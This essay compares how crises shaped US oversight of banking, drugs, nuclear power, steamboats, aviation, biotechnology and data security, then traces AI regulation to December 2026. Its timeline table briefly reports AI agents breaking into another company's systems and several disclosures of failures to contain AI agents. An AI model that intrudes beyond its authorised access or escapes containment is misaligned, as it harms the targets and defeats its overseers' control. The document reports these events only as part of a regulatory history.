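| Undercapitalised | under 8% | under 6% | under 4.5% | under 4% |
| Significantly undercapitalised | under 6% | under 4% | under 3% | under 3% |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | | | |

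A bank must pass every test in the row to count as well or adequately capitalised.

A hypothetical bank has $1,000 million in assets, or $700 million after risk-weighting. It has $60 million of shareholders' money and $15 million of long-term debt that counts as capital. Its total capital ratio is 75/700, or 10.7 per cent, its Tier 1 and common equity ratios are both 8.6 per cent, and its leverage ratio is 6 per cent. It is well capitalised and faces no special legal requirements.

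Now suppose it loses $20 million on business loans. Shareholders' money falls to $40 million and weighted assets to $680 million. The total ratio is 8.1 per cent and the leverage ratio 4.1 per cent, both still adequate, but the Tier 1 ratio is 5.9 per cent, just under the minimum, so the bank is undercapitalised. It has 45 days to submit a plan for restoring its capital, and any company that owns it must guarantee the plan, up to a limit. It cannot pay dividends, and it needs permission to open branches or buy other firms.

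After another $15 million of losses, the bank has $25 million of shareholders' money, a Tier 1 ratio of 3.8 per cent and a leverage ratio of 2.6 per cent. It is significantly undercapitalised, so the supervisor must take at least one stronger step, such as making it sell new shares, merge or replace its directors. Senior executives cannot get a bonus without official approval.

After losing another $7 million, the bank has $18 million of capital against $958 million of assets, or 1.9 per cent. The supervisor then has 90 days to appoint a receiver, unless the supervisor and the FDIC agree and record why something else would work better. They can extend the deadline, but only for a limited time unless they certify that the bank is viable. The rule is meant to close a bank while it still has some capital, so that the insurance fund loses little or nothing.

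This removes much of the discretion that had let the Bank Board wait, but it depends on accurate capital figures. Banks often keep bad loans on their books at full value until late, so a bank that reports 2 per cent capital may actually have negative capital. The GAO reported in 2011 that every bank that had gone through the process since 2008 because of falling capital and then failed had still cost the deposit insurance fund money. Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, was officially well capitalised on the day it closed in September 2008.

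### Stress tests, then the Dodd-Frank Act

Menand (2021) argues in *Why Supervise Banks?* that bank supervisors weakened their own oversight in the decade before 2008. From the late 1990s they relied more on simple capital rules and less on their own judgement of what banks were doing, because agency leaders believed that shareholders would judge risk better. This is one of several explanations for the crisis, and the two firms whose troubles did the most to spread the panic, the investment bank Lehman Brothers and the insurer AIG, were not ordinary banks.

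In early 2009 investors no longer trusted the accounts of the biggest banks. The Fed and the other supervisors collected data on the loans and trading of the 19 largest, and estimated what each would lose over two years in the expected recession and in a worse one. They compared the results with the capital each bank would need to keep lending, and published their findings for each bank on 7 May. Losses in the worse case could reach about $600 billion, and ten banks had to raise a total of $75 billion. The Treasury had promised to provide any capital that private investors would not.

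As with the bank holiday of 1933, the effect of the examination is hard to separate from that of the public money behind it. But the test did change what supervisors looked at, because a stress test estimates losses that have not happened yet, while an ordinary capital ratio reflects past losses.

No new statute had been needed. The Dodd-Frank Act, which President Obama signed in July 2010, made the tests annual for banks with more than $50 billion in assets. The Fed used the results to stop weak banks from paying dividends or buying back their shares. Menand describes this as a revival of old-fashioned supervision, and banks did build up their capital and change their business in the following years.

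The rest of the Act corresponds only partly to what went wrong in the crisis. A new council of regulators could place large firms that were not banks under the Fed's supervision, a direct response to Lehman and AIG. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took over consumer rules from several agencies. The idea for it came from a 2007 article by Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, before the worst of the crisis, but the bureau addressed the bad mortgages behind it. The Volcker rule barred banks from trading on their own account, though even its defenders admit that such trading had not caused the crash. Congress did nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies that had needed a very large rescue.

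### Romano and Coffee on legislating in a crisis

Dodd-Frank revived a dispute between two law professors, Roberta Romano of Yale and John Coffee of Columbia. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, argues that financial laws come at the worst possible time, because legislators who want to be re-elected must act before anybody understands what went wrong. They therefore adopt existing proposals made for other reasons, much as Kingdon described. Her best example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Congress took its costly rule on auditing companies' internal controls from the 1991 banking law, and nobody asked whether a rule for banks would suit public companies of every size.

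She also thinks that legislators leave the details to agencies so that they can claim credit and avoid blame. Dodd-Frank called for 400 sets of rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary the agencies had missed 104 deadlines. Such a law is hard to repeal because a repeal has to get past both chambers of Congress and the president, and large firms that have paid to comply may come to like rules that keep out smaller rivals.

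Romano proposes that a crisis law lapse after five or six years unless Congress renews it. Before Congress decided, a panel of independent experts would judge the law against criteria written into the statute, such as whether banks had become safer and whether small businesses were paying more for credit. If the congressional committees ignored the panel's recommendation, the recommendation would automatically go to a floor vote.

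Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, starts from Mancur Olson's theory that small, well-funded groups beat large, scattered ones. Investors and depositors are scattered, and nobody lobbies full-time against the risk of a general collapse, because reducing that risk also means less lending. Only a crisis gives politicians enough reason to organise the public. Afterwards the industry regains its advantage, agencies write weak rules and enforce them half-heartedly, and eventually Congress cuts the law back. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve". On this view, giving the law an expiry date would help the banks, because the vote on renewal would come after the public had stopped paying attention. Coffee accepts that hurried laws contain mistakes but thinks officials usually repair them without an expiry date.

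Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers lobby all the time, and that business is often divided. She also accuses Coffee of contradicting himself, because agencies that the industry dominates cannot also be sensibly correcting Congress's errors. That objection is weaker than it looks, because industry pressure can remove foolish rules as well as useful ones, and the industry has no reason to distinguish between them. Her stronger point is that a public review with hearings would be harder to capture than rulemaking, which hardly anyone watches.

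Romano's evidence for expiry dates is thin. It comes mostly from reviews of state agencies since the 1970s, which brought some improvements but never ended a major agency. Her account of the Basel Committee also suggests that time and expertise are not enough to produce good rules. The committee took years over its accords, yet Japan, the United States and the Europeans each got a favoured type of asset counted as capital. The low risk weights for mortgages and government bonds encouraged banks everywhere to hold the same assets. Romano blames markets that change too fast for anyone to regulate well. If she is right, regulators reviewing a rule after six years would know more about the last crisis but not necessarily about the next one.

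In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, Romano (2024) tested statistically whether crises drive banking law, using 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010 on an FDIC list. She counted a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three crises or within two years afterwards. Ten laws met this definition, six of them from the savings and loan years. Her estimate implies that the odds of a major banking law in a given year were nearly four times as high in these periods as outside them. The crisis-driven laws also contained more regulation than the others and led to more of it.

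*Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) ranked statutes by how often later sources cite them and found that the crisis theory fits securities laws strongly but banking laws "far less so". Romano rejects their list of statutes, but her results are not far from theirs. By her definition, crisis periods cover a quarter of the years and 40 per cent of the major banking laws, so most of those laws still passed at other times. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) likewise attributes such laws to a wide range of events. Coffee's claim that reform can pass only in a crisis is therefore too strong, at least for banking.

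### The 2018 rollback and Silicon Valley Bank

Regulators never implemented part of Dodd-Frank, and Congress and the Fed later loosened other parts. The Act required regulators to restrict pay that rewarded reckless risk-taking, and they proposed rules in 2011 and 2016 but adopted neither. In May 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for the strictest supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. The Fed could still apply tougher standards to banks with more than $100 billion in assets and still had to run periodic stress tests on them. In 2019 it used its discretion mostly to loosen the rules further.

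Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, saw his cycle at work and was surprised only by its speed, since the laws of the 1930s had lasted about half a century. He wrote that reform had come more slowly in Europe but nobody was undoing it, perhaps because no single party can win control of the European Union's institutions. He conceded that the $50 billion threshold had probably been too low, and that the failure of one of the newly exempt banks was unlikely to be another Lehman. But he pointed out that Countrywide had been this size, and argued that banks with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets needed more supervision.

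Silicon Valley Bank had $209 billion in assets and held the deposits of technology companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the money into long-term government-backed bonds, which was essentially the mistake the savings and loans had made. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds it meant to hold to maturity lost about $15 billion in value, nearly as much as the bank's $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules allowed the bank to keep those bonds on its books at cost, so it still counted as well capitalised and never met the 1991 triggers.

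On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. About 94 per cent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the morning after, when regulators closed the bank. Officials then used the exception in the 1991 law to protect every depositor.

Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure on 28 April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers, but he also found that examiners had been slow to see how serious its problems were and slower to insist that it fix them. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Barr thought a 2018 law and the Fed's 2019 rules had lowered standards, and that a change of attitude among the Fed's leaders had made staff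 hesitant. In December 2022 the bank would have been about 9 per cent short of the liquid assets required under the earlier rules.

Barr had helped to write Dodd-Frank as a Treasury official, so he had some reason to blame its rollback. Stricter stress tests might not have helped, because the Fed's scenarios for a severe recession had assumed low or falling interest rates. That fits Romano's complaint that regulators prepare for the previous crisis. The complaint does not explain as well why supervisors were reluctant to act on what they already knew. As in earlier crises, they waited, and the bank's capital ratio did not compel them to act.

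Congress did not respond with a major banking law. A bill to take back executives' pay cleared a Senate committee by 21 votes to 2 and went no further. Romano's theory holds that Congress always responds to a financial crisis, though she could reasonably say that three large bank failures in one spring did not amount to one. The rescue may explain more of the inaction, because every depositor got paid and hardly anybody except the banks' shareholders had a loss to be angry about. Regulators proposed in July 2023 to make all banks above $100 billion count losses on bonds like these in their capital. The banks campaigned hard against the wider package, and the agencies had not adopted it when the administration changed in January 2025.

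### Loosening supervision without a new law

Regulators then loosened supervision. In October 2025 the Fed announced plans to cut its Board's supervision and regulation staff by about 30 per cent by the end of 2026. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and documents. The following month the Fed changed its ratings so that a large bank with one weak score out of three could still count as well managed. The Comptroller and the FDIC proposed to limit examiners' formal criticisms mainly to practices that could do material financial harm. From January 2026 the Comptroller dropped community-bank examination requirements that went beyond the statute.

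After banks sued in December 2024, the Fed proposed in 2025 to publish its stress test models and invite comments on its scenarios. Menand had objected to a milder version of this some years earlier, arguing that a bank that knows the model can arrange its business to pass. The banks answer that the results determine how much capital they must hold, and that a government should not set such a requirement by a secret formula.

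The case of Silicon Valley Bank offers evidence for both sides. Bowman argues that examiners issued 31 findings without ever forcing the bank to address the two risks that caused it to fail. But the bank's poor risk management was an early sign of trouble, visible well before its losses became material. A supervisor who must wait for evidence of financial harm may not get it until the week of the run.

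These changes fit Coffee's account better than Romano's. Romano expects agencies' rules to be about as durable as statutes, but the Fed loosened its own rules in 2019 and again in 2025 without much difficulty. The 1991 law, which left supervisors little choice, has kept its basic structure for more than thirty years. An expiry date would not obviously have helped either. A review of Dodd-Frank after five or six years would have come in 2015 or 2016, when interest rates were near zero and Silicon Valley Bank, with about $45 billion in assets, was still below even the original threshold.

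## The cases compared, with others where disaster and regulation came apart

Federal oversight changed after each of eight American crises, from the Panic of 1907 to the crash of 2008. The answers to the four questions differ a good deal from crisis to crisis.

| Event and law | Already drafted or in place | Effect on timing | Provisions that answer the event's causes | Settled afterwards | Years from first proposal to law |
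|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panic of 1907; Federal Reserve Act, 1913 | Regular examination of national banks | Weak: the law took six years | Emergency lending | How the agencies shared reports | 6 for a central bank |
| Bank failures of 1930–33; deposit insurance, 1933 | Insurance bills since 1886, state schemes since 1829 | Strong | Deposit insurance | Permanent fund and flat premium | 47 |
| Elixir deaths; drug Act of 1938 | Most of the bill, with the FDA as enforcer | Moderate | Safety evidence before sale | Prescription-only drugs | 5 for the main bill, under 1 for the new-drug clause |
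| Thalidomide; drug amendments of 1962 | Proof of effectiveness, factory standards, advertising rules | Strong | Control of trials, patients' consent | Trial phases, definition of a sound study | 1 for effectiveness, 25 for compulsory approval |
| Reactor controversy; Energy Reorganization Act, 1974 | Two-step licences, cooling criteria, environmental reviews | Weaker than that of the oil embargo | The NRC's research office | How strict the NRC would be | About 17 for a separate regulator |
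| Three Mile Island; reorganisation of 1980 | The NRC and its licences | Strong for detailed standards | Operator training, emergency plans, one person in charge | Combined licences | About 1 for a stronger chairman |
| Savings and loan collapse; laws of 1989 and 1991 | Bank examination, minimum capital | Strong, once the insurance funds ran short | Abolition of the Bank Board, prompt corrective action | Most capital thresholds | 3 for prompt corrective action |
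| Crash of 2008; Dodd-Frank Act, 2010 | Stress tests, the plan for a consumer bureau | Strong | Supervision of large firms that were not banks | Hundreds of rules, some later loosened | 3 for the consumer bureau |

The last column is rough because it depends on how closely an old proposal must resemble the law to count. Tracing central banking back to the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, would change the 6 to 122.

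Even so, the provisions that had waited longest tend to be the least related to the event that got them passed. Advocates had wanted positive approval of drugs and a separate reactor regulator for many years, and neither did much to address what had just gone wrong. The 1938 new-drug clause and the 1962 consent rule fit their events closely, and each took less than a year. Deposit insurance is the big exception, because it was the oldest proposal and directly addressed the cause of the runs. Prompt corrective action is a smaller exception, because economists drafted it in response to the savings and loan collapse.

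Events explain when oversight changed better than they explain the form it took. Only the 1938 drug clause changed three of the four features of oversight in direct response to one disaster. Events don't fully explain the timing either, because the Federal Reserve Act took so long to pass after the Panic of 1907 and an oil embargo hurried the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974.

### The selection problem

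All eight crises happened in industries that ended up with a powerful federal regulator, so they can't show how often a disaster leads to one. Suppose a country has 200 serious industrial accidents in a century and passes ten big safety laws, eight of them within two years of an accident. Then 80 per cent of the laws followed accidents, but only 4 per cent of the accidents were followed by a law. Neither figure shows whether accidents matter, because with two accidents a year almost any law would pass soon after one. Finding out would require comparing the years after accidents with quieter years. Romano made this kind of comparison for banking laws and found that most of them passed outside crisis periods.

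The search for AI precedents has the same problem. Anderson-Samways and colleagues criticized earlier researchers for picking case studies by intuition, and instead systematically selected "extreme" cases, meaning the agencies with the highest scores. Their method is an improvement, but it omits disasters after which Congress did nothing, because those produced no agency to score.

Some of the missing cases are in the same three industries, where disasters did not always lead to new oversight. Dinitrophenol poisoned people for years without leading to a new-drug clause, four national banking panics between 1873 and 1893 produced no new federal agency, and the partial meltdown near Detroit in 1966 did not change the Atomic Energy Commission. Cases from other industries depart in different ways from the supposed sequence of disaster followed by regulation.

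### Steamboat boilers, 1838 to 1871

Boilers burst often on early American steamboats. Alabama began requiring inspections in 1826, and according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, five other legislatures in the West and South followed over the next decade. These laws applied only to travel within a single state, so they were nearly useless on rivers that crossed several. President Andrew Jackson asked Congress for a federal law in 1833.

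On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at once as the boat left Cincinnati, and about 150 of the 260 to 280 people on board were killed or missing. Congress passed a Steamboat Act on 7 July. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 law-review note, describes an Act that required each boat to get a certificate from an inspector but hardly told the inspector what to look for. Hulls had to be sound, engines safe and lifeboats "suitable". Federal district judges appointed the inspectors, who could have no financial interest in building steamboats. This sensible rule excluded most of the people who understood boilers, so judges often appointed inspectors with doubtful qualifications, and standards differed from port to port.

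Steamboat explosions continued, and seven of them killed more than 700 people in the eight months before August 1852, according to *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry. On 28 July, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson after racing a rival, with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats aboard. At least seventy people died, many of them rich or well known, and a much stronger law passed 33 days later.

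The 1852 Act listed the materials that builders could use for boilers. Inspectors had to test each boiler by filling it with water under pressure, and to check the safety valves and fusible plugs. Pilots and engineers had to prove their competence and get a licence. Boats had to carry set numbers of lifeboats, life preservers and fire extinguishers. Nine supervising inspectors oversaw the system, according to Stein's *Steamboat Regulatory Documents* (1992). A statute this technical would have taken more than a month to write. In a letter printed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law* (1853), an engineer recalled spending considerable time on getting it passed.

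The same engineer claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries in the first seven months under the new law, compared with more than 500 in the same months of 1852. He was not neutral, and seven months is a short period. But *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, a statistical study of explosions, deaths and traffic, also finds that the 1852 law cut explosions dramatically at first and that the 1838 law did not. It also finds that boilers had been getting steadily safer per passenger-mile from the beginning, and that the government's research into why they burst may have saved more lives than either law.

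The 1838 and 1852 laws followed similar kinds of disaster, so the disasters cannot explain why the first law was weak and the second strong. Fourteen years of experience is a better explanation, because most of what Congress added in 1852 filled gaps in the first law. The 2026 note attributes the first law's weakness to its vague text and criticizes California's vetoed AI bill, SB 1047, for the same fault. Vagueness was probably a large part of the problem in 1838, but a precise law would also have needed competent inspectors, and few were available.

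Congress responded most slowly to the deadliest American wreck. The *Sultana* exploded near Memphis on 27 April 1865 with more than 2,400 people aboard, mostly Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons, and the disaster probably killed over 1,700 of them. Congress did not overhaul the law until 1871. Newspapers were full of Lincoln's murder and the end of the war, and the victims were soldiers, whereas the *Henry Clay* had carried prominent New Yorkers. The *Sultana* was also violating existing law, with a badly patched boiler and several times its proper load, so the remedy was to enforce that law. The 1871 Act created the Steamboat Inspection Service. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, which inherited the work, the Act put the supervising inspectors under a single chief and let them license and discipline captains and chief mates. Inspectors could now also limit the number of passengers.

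### The Air Commerce Act of 1926

Aviation was dangerous in the early 1920s, but no single disaster prompted the first federal air safety law. Aircraft makers and the first airlines lobbied for it. Travelling pilots in cheap war-surplus planes crashed often, which frightened passengers, insurers and investors. The companies believed commercial flying would not grow until the government certified planes and pilots as fit. Congress had been considering bills since soon after the First World War.

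One accident did play a part. In September 1925 the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 of its crew, and Colonel Billy Mitchell of the Army Air Service publicly accused his superiors of criminal negligence. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to review aviation policy, mainly military. The board also recommended that the Commerce Department regulate civil aviation, and Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The airship's loss may have brought the law forward, as the oil embargo hastened the creation of the NRC, but it had nothing to do with licensing airmail pilots.

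The Secretary of Commerce could now license pilots, certify aircraft, set traffic rules and investigate accidents. He also had to foster air commerce, which suited the companies. Accidents mattered more to later aviation law than to the founding statute. A collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956, which killed 128 people, led to a new federal agency in 1958 with control of all the country's airspace. In 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote aviation that the Federal Aviation Administration had inherited from the Secretary.

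The Air Commerce Act of 1926 is evidence that an industry can accept strict rules without a catastrophe first. But airlines at the time needed the public to believe that flying was safe before they could sell many tickets. An industry whose customers are already buying has much less reason to ask for government inspection.

### The recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected, and he postponed the experiment. As methods for joining DNA from different species improved, the worry spread. Although nobody had fallen ill, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks.

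About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most American biomedical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments, sorted the rest into four levels of laboratory containment, and required specially weakened bacteria for the riskier ones.

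The organisers deliberately limited Asilomar to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, and NIH's guidelines covered only what the scientists had discussed. NIH's main sanction was to withdraw grants, so private companies could ignore the rules, though most followed them voluntarily. Congress considered more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 but passed none, partly because the feared accidents had not happened and scientists lobbied against the bills. NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978.

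Oversight can therefore start without harm or even a near miss, but the conditions in this case were unusual. The people who understood the risk also did the work, they were few enough to fit in a conference centre, and a single agency paid most of them. They also did not have to give up a product already on sale, which may be why so many of them honoured the pause.

### The Equifax breach of 2017

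Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, announced on 7 September 2017 that intruders had copied the personal records of well over 100 million people, a number later put at about 147 million. The records included Social Security numbers, birth dates and addresses. The intruders had used a flaw in common web software that Equifax had failed to fix, although a repair had been available since March.

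The Equifax breach affected nearly half of Americans, became public on a single day, and was caused by simple negligence. Members of Congress had also been introducing many bills on data security or breach notices since 2003. Both parties attacked the company at hearings, but Congress passed no general data security law. It did make credit freezes free, in the May 2018 banking law that also raised the threshold for strict bank supervision. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal agencies and the states.

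The stalemate over a federal law began before the breach. Business groups wanted one federal standard that would override state laws, while state attorneys general and consumer advocates wanted to keep the stronger state rules and let victims sue. By 2018 all fifty states required companies to notify people of breaches, so each side could accept having no federal law. The harm was also hard to see, because it could not be photographed and people whose identities are stolen two years later can rarely prove which company lost their data.

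### What comparative research finds

According to Birkland's profile at the Scholars Strategy Network, his 1997 book on disasters found that official attention increases with news coverage and damage, but that the politics of each field strongly affect what follows. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. Three Mile Island had less concrete results, because its effects were harder to see and the two sides on nuclear power were already entrenched.

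The contrast is useful but probably understates the impact of Three Mile Island, because much of it occurred outside Congress. The accident's largest effects were on the NRC's detailed standards and the utilities' own institute. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) adds that interest groups try to widen or contain an issue after an event, and that the make-up of those groups affects how far the issue spreads.

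In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland turned from attention to policy change, since Congress can hold hearings on a disaster for a year and change nothing. He distinguishes new laws and rules from changes in alliances and in how people understand a problem. In his account, law changes only if the event gets media coverage and matters to a large part of the public, groups are already working on the issue, and somebody has policy ideas ready. The Equifax breach met at least the conditions for media coverage, public importance and available policy ideas. He studied aviation security, homeland security, earthquakes and hurricanes, but the September 11 attacks dominate the first two, so these are not four independent tests. He also found that a disaster can make policy worse elsewhere. The turn towards terrorism after 2001 weakened the government's ability to handle natural disasters, which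 became clear during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

*Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Balleisen and three colleagues, compares how rich democracies responded to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises. Balleisen (2014) listed the chapters while the work was under way. The nuclear chapters covered American accidents and the German, French and Japanese responses, and the finance chapters went back to the Great Depression in Britain, France and the United States. The responses described range from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to tougher standards, disclosure rules, new incentives and the reorganisation of whole agencies.

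In *Recalibrating risk*, the closing chapter, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) say that they chose cases in which some change typically followed a crisis, and that they were asking how regulation changes after a crisis, not whether it does. The project therefore does not measure how often crises lead to regulation. They offer mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as possible examples of crises without much regulatory change. They cite the Acid Rain Program in the 1990 Clean Air Act as a major reform that no crisis preceded. They also repeat a complaint by Carpenter and Sin that scholars had hardly tested the common belief that crises spur regulation.

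Comparing several governments' responses to the same event can still test the strong version of the claim. The Japanese earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, one of three crises that open Balleisen and colleagues' book, caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant and forced tens of thousands of people to leave their homes. Germany shut eight reactors within months and set a date for closing the rest. France kept its reactors and required safety upgrades. Japan took nuclear regulation away from the ministry that promoted the industry, much as Congress had done 37 years earlier. The NRC ordered American plants to add backup equipment but kept its own structure. If the accident determined the form of oversight, these responses should have looked more alike. Before the accident, German governments had been arguing over a nuclear exit for more than a decade, and France drew most of its electricity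 from reactors. However, all the governments except Japan's were reacting to another country's disaster, so the comparison is weaker evidence of how a country responds to its own.

### What explains the form, if not the disaster

Four other possible explanations for a regulatory regime's form are the agencies that already existed, the draft legislation that was ready, industry interests and the party in power. Each explains some features of a regime better than others.

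Existing agencies best explain who was given authority to decide. Congress gave drug applications to the FDA and aviation to a department that was already close to business. Recombinant DNA was left to the body that paid for the research, so the penalty for breaking the rules was a lost grant. No suitable agency existed for steamboats, so in 1838 Congress relied on district judges, who knew nothing about boilers but were already in the ports. In 1852 it tied enforcement to the papers that every vessel already needed, so a passenger steamer could not get a licence until it met the fire and boiler rules. The FDIC is the main counterexample, because Congress created it although two federal bank supervisors already existed.

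Drafts written before a disaster explain what officials review better than they explain whether a law passes. Kefauver's staff had drafted a requirement for proof of effectiveness before the public heard of thalidomide, and the reactor licensing rules of 1954 survived the breakup of the agency that wrote them. But data security bills had been pending for 14 years when Equifax was breached, and Congress did not pass deposit insurance bills after the panics of 1893 and 1907. Proposals can also compete, as those for a central bank, deposit insurance and nationwide branching did in 1907.

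Industry interests often decide which competing draft loses. Small banks blocked branching, and drug companies got rid of Kefauver's compulsory licences. Companies sometimes favour regulation, too. The 2026 note on steamboats also covers the Meat Inspection Act of 1906, which the largest meatpackers first resisted and then supported once *The Jungle* had scared their customers. They wanted taxpayers to pay for inspection, and got that, while smaller rivals found the requirements harder to meet. Competitors can also use safety law to hold back a new technology. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited steam road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least sixty yards ahead with a red flag. There had been fatal accidents, but horse-carriage operators and railways had also lobbied hard for limits.

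This explanation is weakest right after a scandal. The drug industry and the medical association fought the effectiveness clause in 1961 but could not stop it in 1962. Disasters seem to matter most by briefly weakening the opponents of a draft that would otherwise have failed.

Party control explains less than one might expect, at least for founding laws. A Democratic Congress passed the 1852 steamboat law and a Whig president signed it, Republicans wrote the Air Commerce Act, and both chambers passed the 1962 drug amendments unanimously. Data security bills stalled under both parties, including one that a Democratic House passed in 2009.

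The Federal Reserve is the clearest case in which an election changed the form of oversight. After the Panic of 1907, Senator Nelson Aldrich, a Republican, proposed a reserve association run mostly by bankers. Democrats campaigned against his plan and won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 1912. Their law kept much of the plan, including regional banks that would lend against sound commercial loans, but President Woodrow Wilson insisted that presidential appointees, not bankers, sit on the board in Washington.

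## When AI oversight is made: the record to December 2026

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois passed the first laws on the most capable AI models before any AI disaster, acting on dangers that researchers and companies had described. The American federal government passed no such law. It used its existing powers to respond to a run of alarming events in 2026, and by December a newly elected Congress wanted to legislate but had not agreed on a bill.

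| Date | Event | Government response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | No disaster | The EU AI Act enters into force, with duties phased in over several years |
| September 2025 | No disaster | California enacts SB 53, on developers of the most capable models |
| December 2025 | No disaster | New York enacts the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 |
| Early 2026 | No disaster | Illinois passes SB 315 |
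| April 2026 | Anthropic reveals Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding security flaws | Months of debate in the Trump administration; the president calls off a signing ceremony in May |
| 2 June 2026 | None | An executive order invites companies to show new models to the government before release |
| June 2026 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department suspends them after three days and relents about two weeks later |
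| July 2026 | OpenAI's AI agents break into Hugging Face, another AI company | No new binding federal rule |
| July and August 2026 | Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute disclose failures to contain AI agents | No new binding federal rule |
| 29 September 2026 | Heads of leading AI companies have called for a slower pace | Six chief executives sign a voluntary accord with the president |
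| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both chambers of Congress | The new Congress meets in January 2027 |
| 16 November 2026 | A spying scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia | The Commerce Department limits Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres |

### Laws without a disaster

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as hiring. Negotiators added duties for general-purpose models in 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming popular, so a successful product did more than any accident to widen the law. Developers of the most powerful models must now test them for serious risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can require a company to withdraw a model. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, describes the Act as the first comprehensive legal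 framework designed specifically to govern AI (LawAI, 2026). European legislators have since softened it. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties on high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the rest is going ahead.

In California, the state senator Scott Wiener first proposed SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale. New York and Illinois have since copied the law. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, helped to pass all three laws, according to *Policy on the AI Exponential*,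 a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Amodei.

In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law, which targeted discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The state later repealed and replaced it. A law that was not prompted by a disaster may be easier to undo, although Congress and the Fed loosened Dodd-Frank within a decade of the crash that prompted it.

### Mythos and the June order

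Bracy reports that Mythos Preview could find thousands of weaknesses in critical systems that the internet depends on. This worried governments even without an attack. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's AI order on its first day. The law firm Lewis Brisbois (2026) calls the administration's later change of course a "notable departure" and names the new models as the catalyst. The House Republican Policy Committee's (2026) one-page summary of the June order also refers readers to an April article about Mythos.

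The change followed months of argument between officials who feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and colleagues who did not want to burden the industry, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Trump planned to sign an order in May but cancelled at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected, and told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it". The order he signed on 2 June was narrower than the May draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

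The June order gave agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for dealing with developers before they release a model (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Companies may let the government examine a model for up to 30 days, and security agencies will develop classified tests to decide which models qualify. The order forbids mandatory licensing or preclearance (Mondaq, 2026), so it gives officials no power to refuse a release.

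This is the first of Trump's orders to give the federal government a role in assessing what advanced AI can do to security, although Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) calls it simply the first. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre already had voluntary agreements to evaluate models before release, under a process that began in the Biden administration (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Mythos led the government to revive and enlarge that process.

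A few days later Anthropic released Fable 5 and a more restricted version, Mythos 5. Three days after the release, the Commerce Department, which administers export controls, ordered the company to suspend them because of what they could do in cyberattacks. Gilman reports in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* that the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later, and that Fable 5 was on general sale again by early July.

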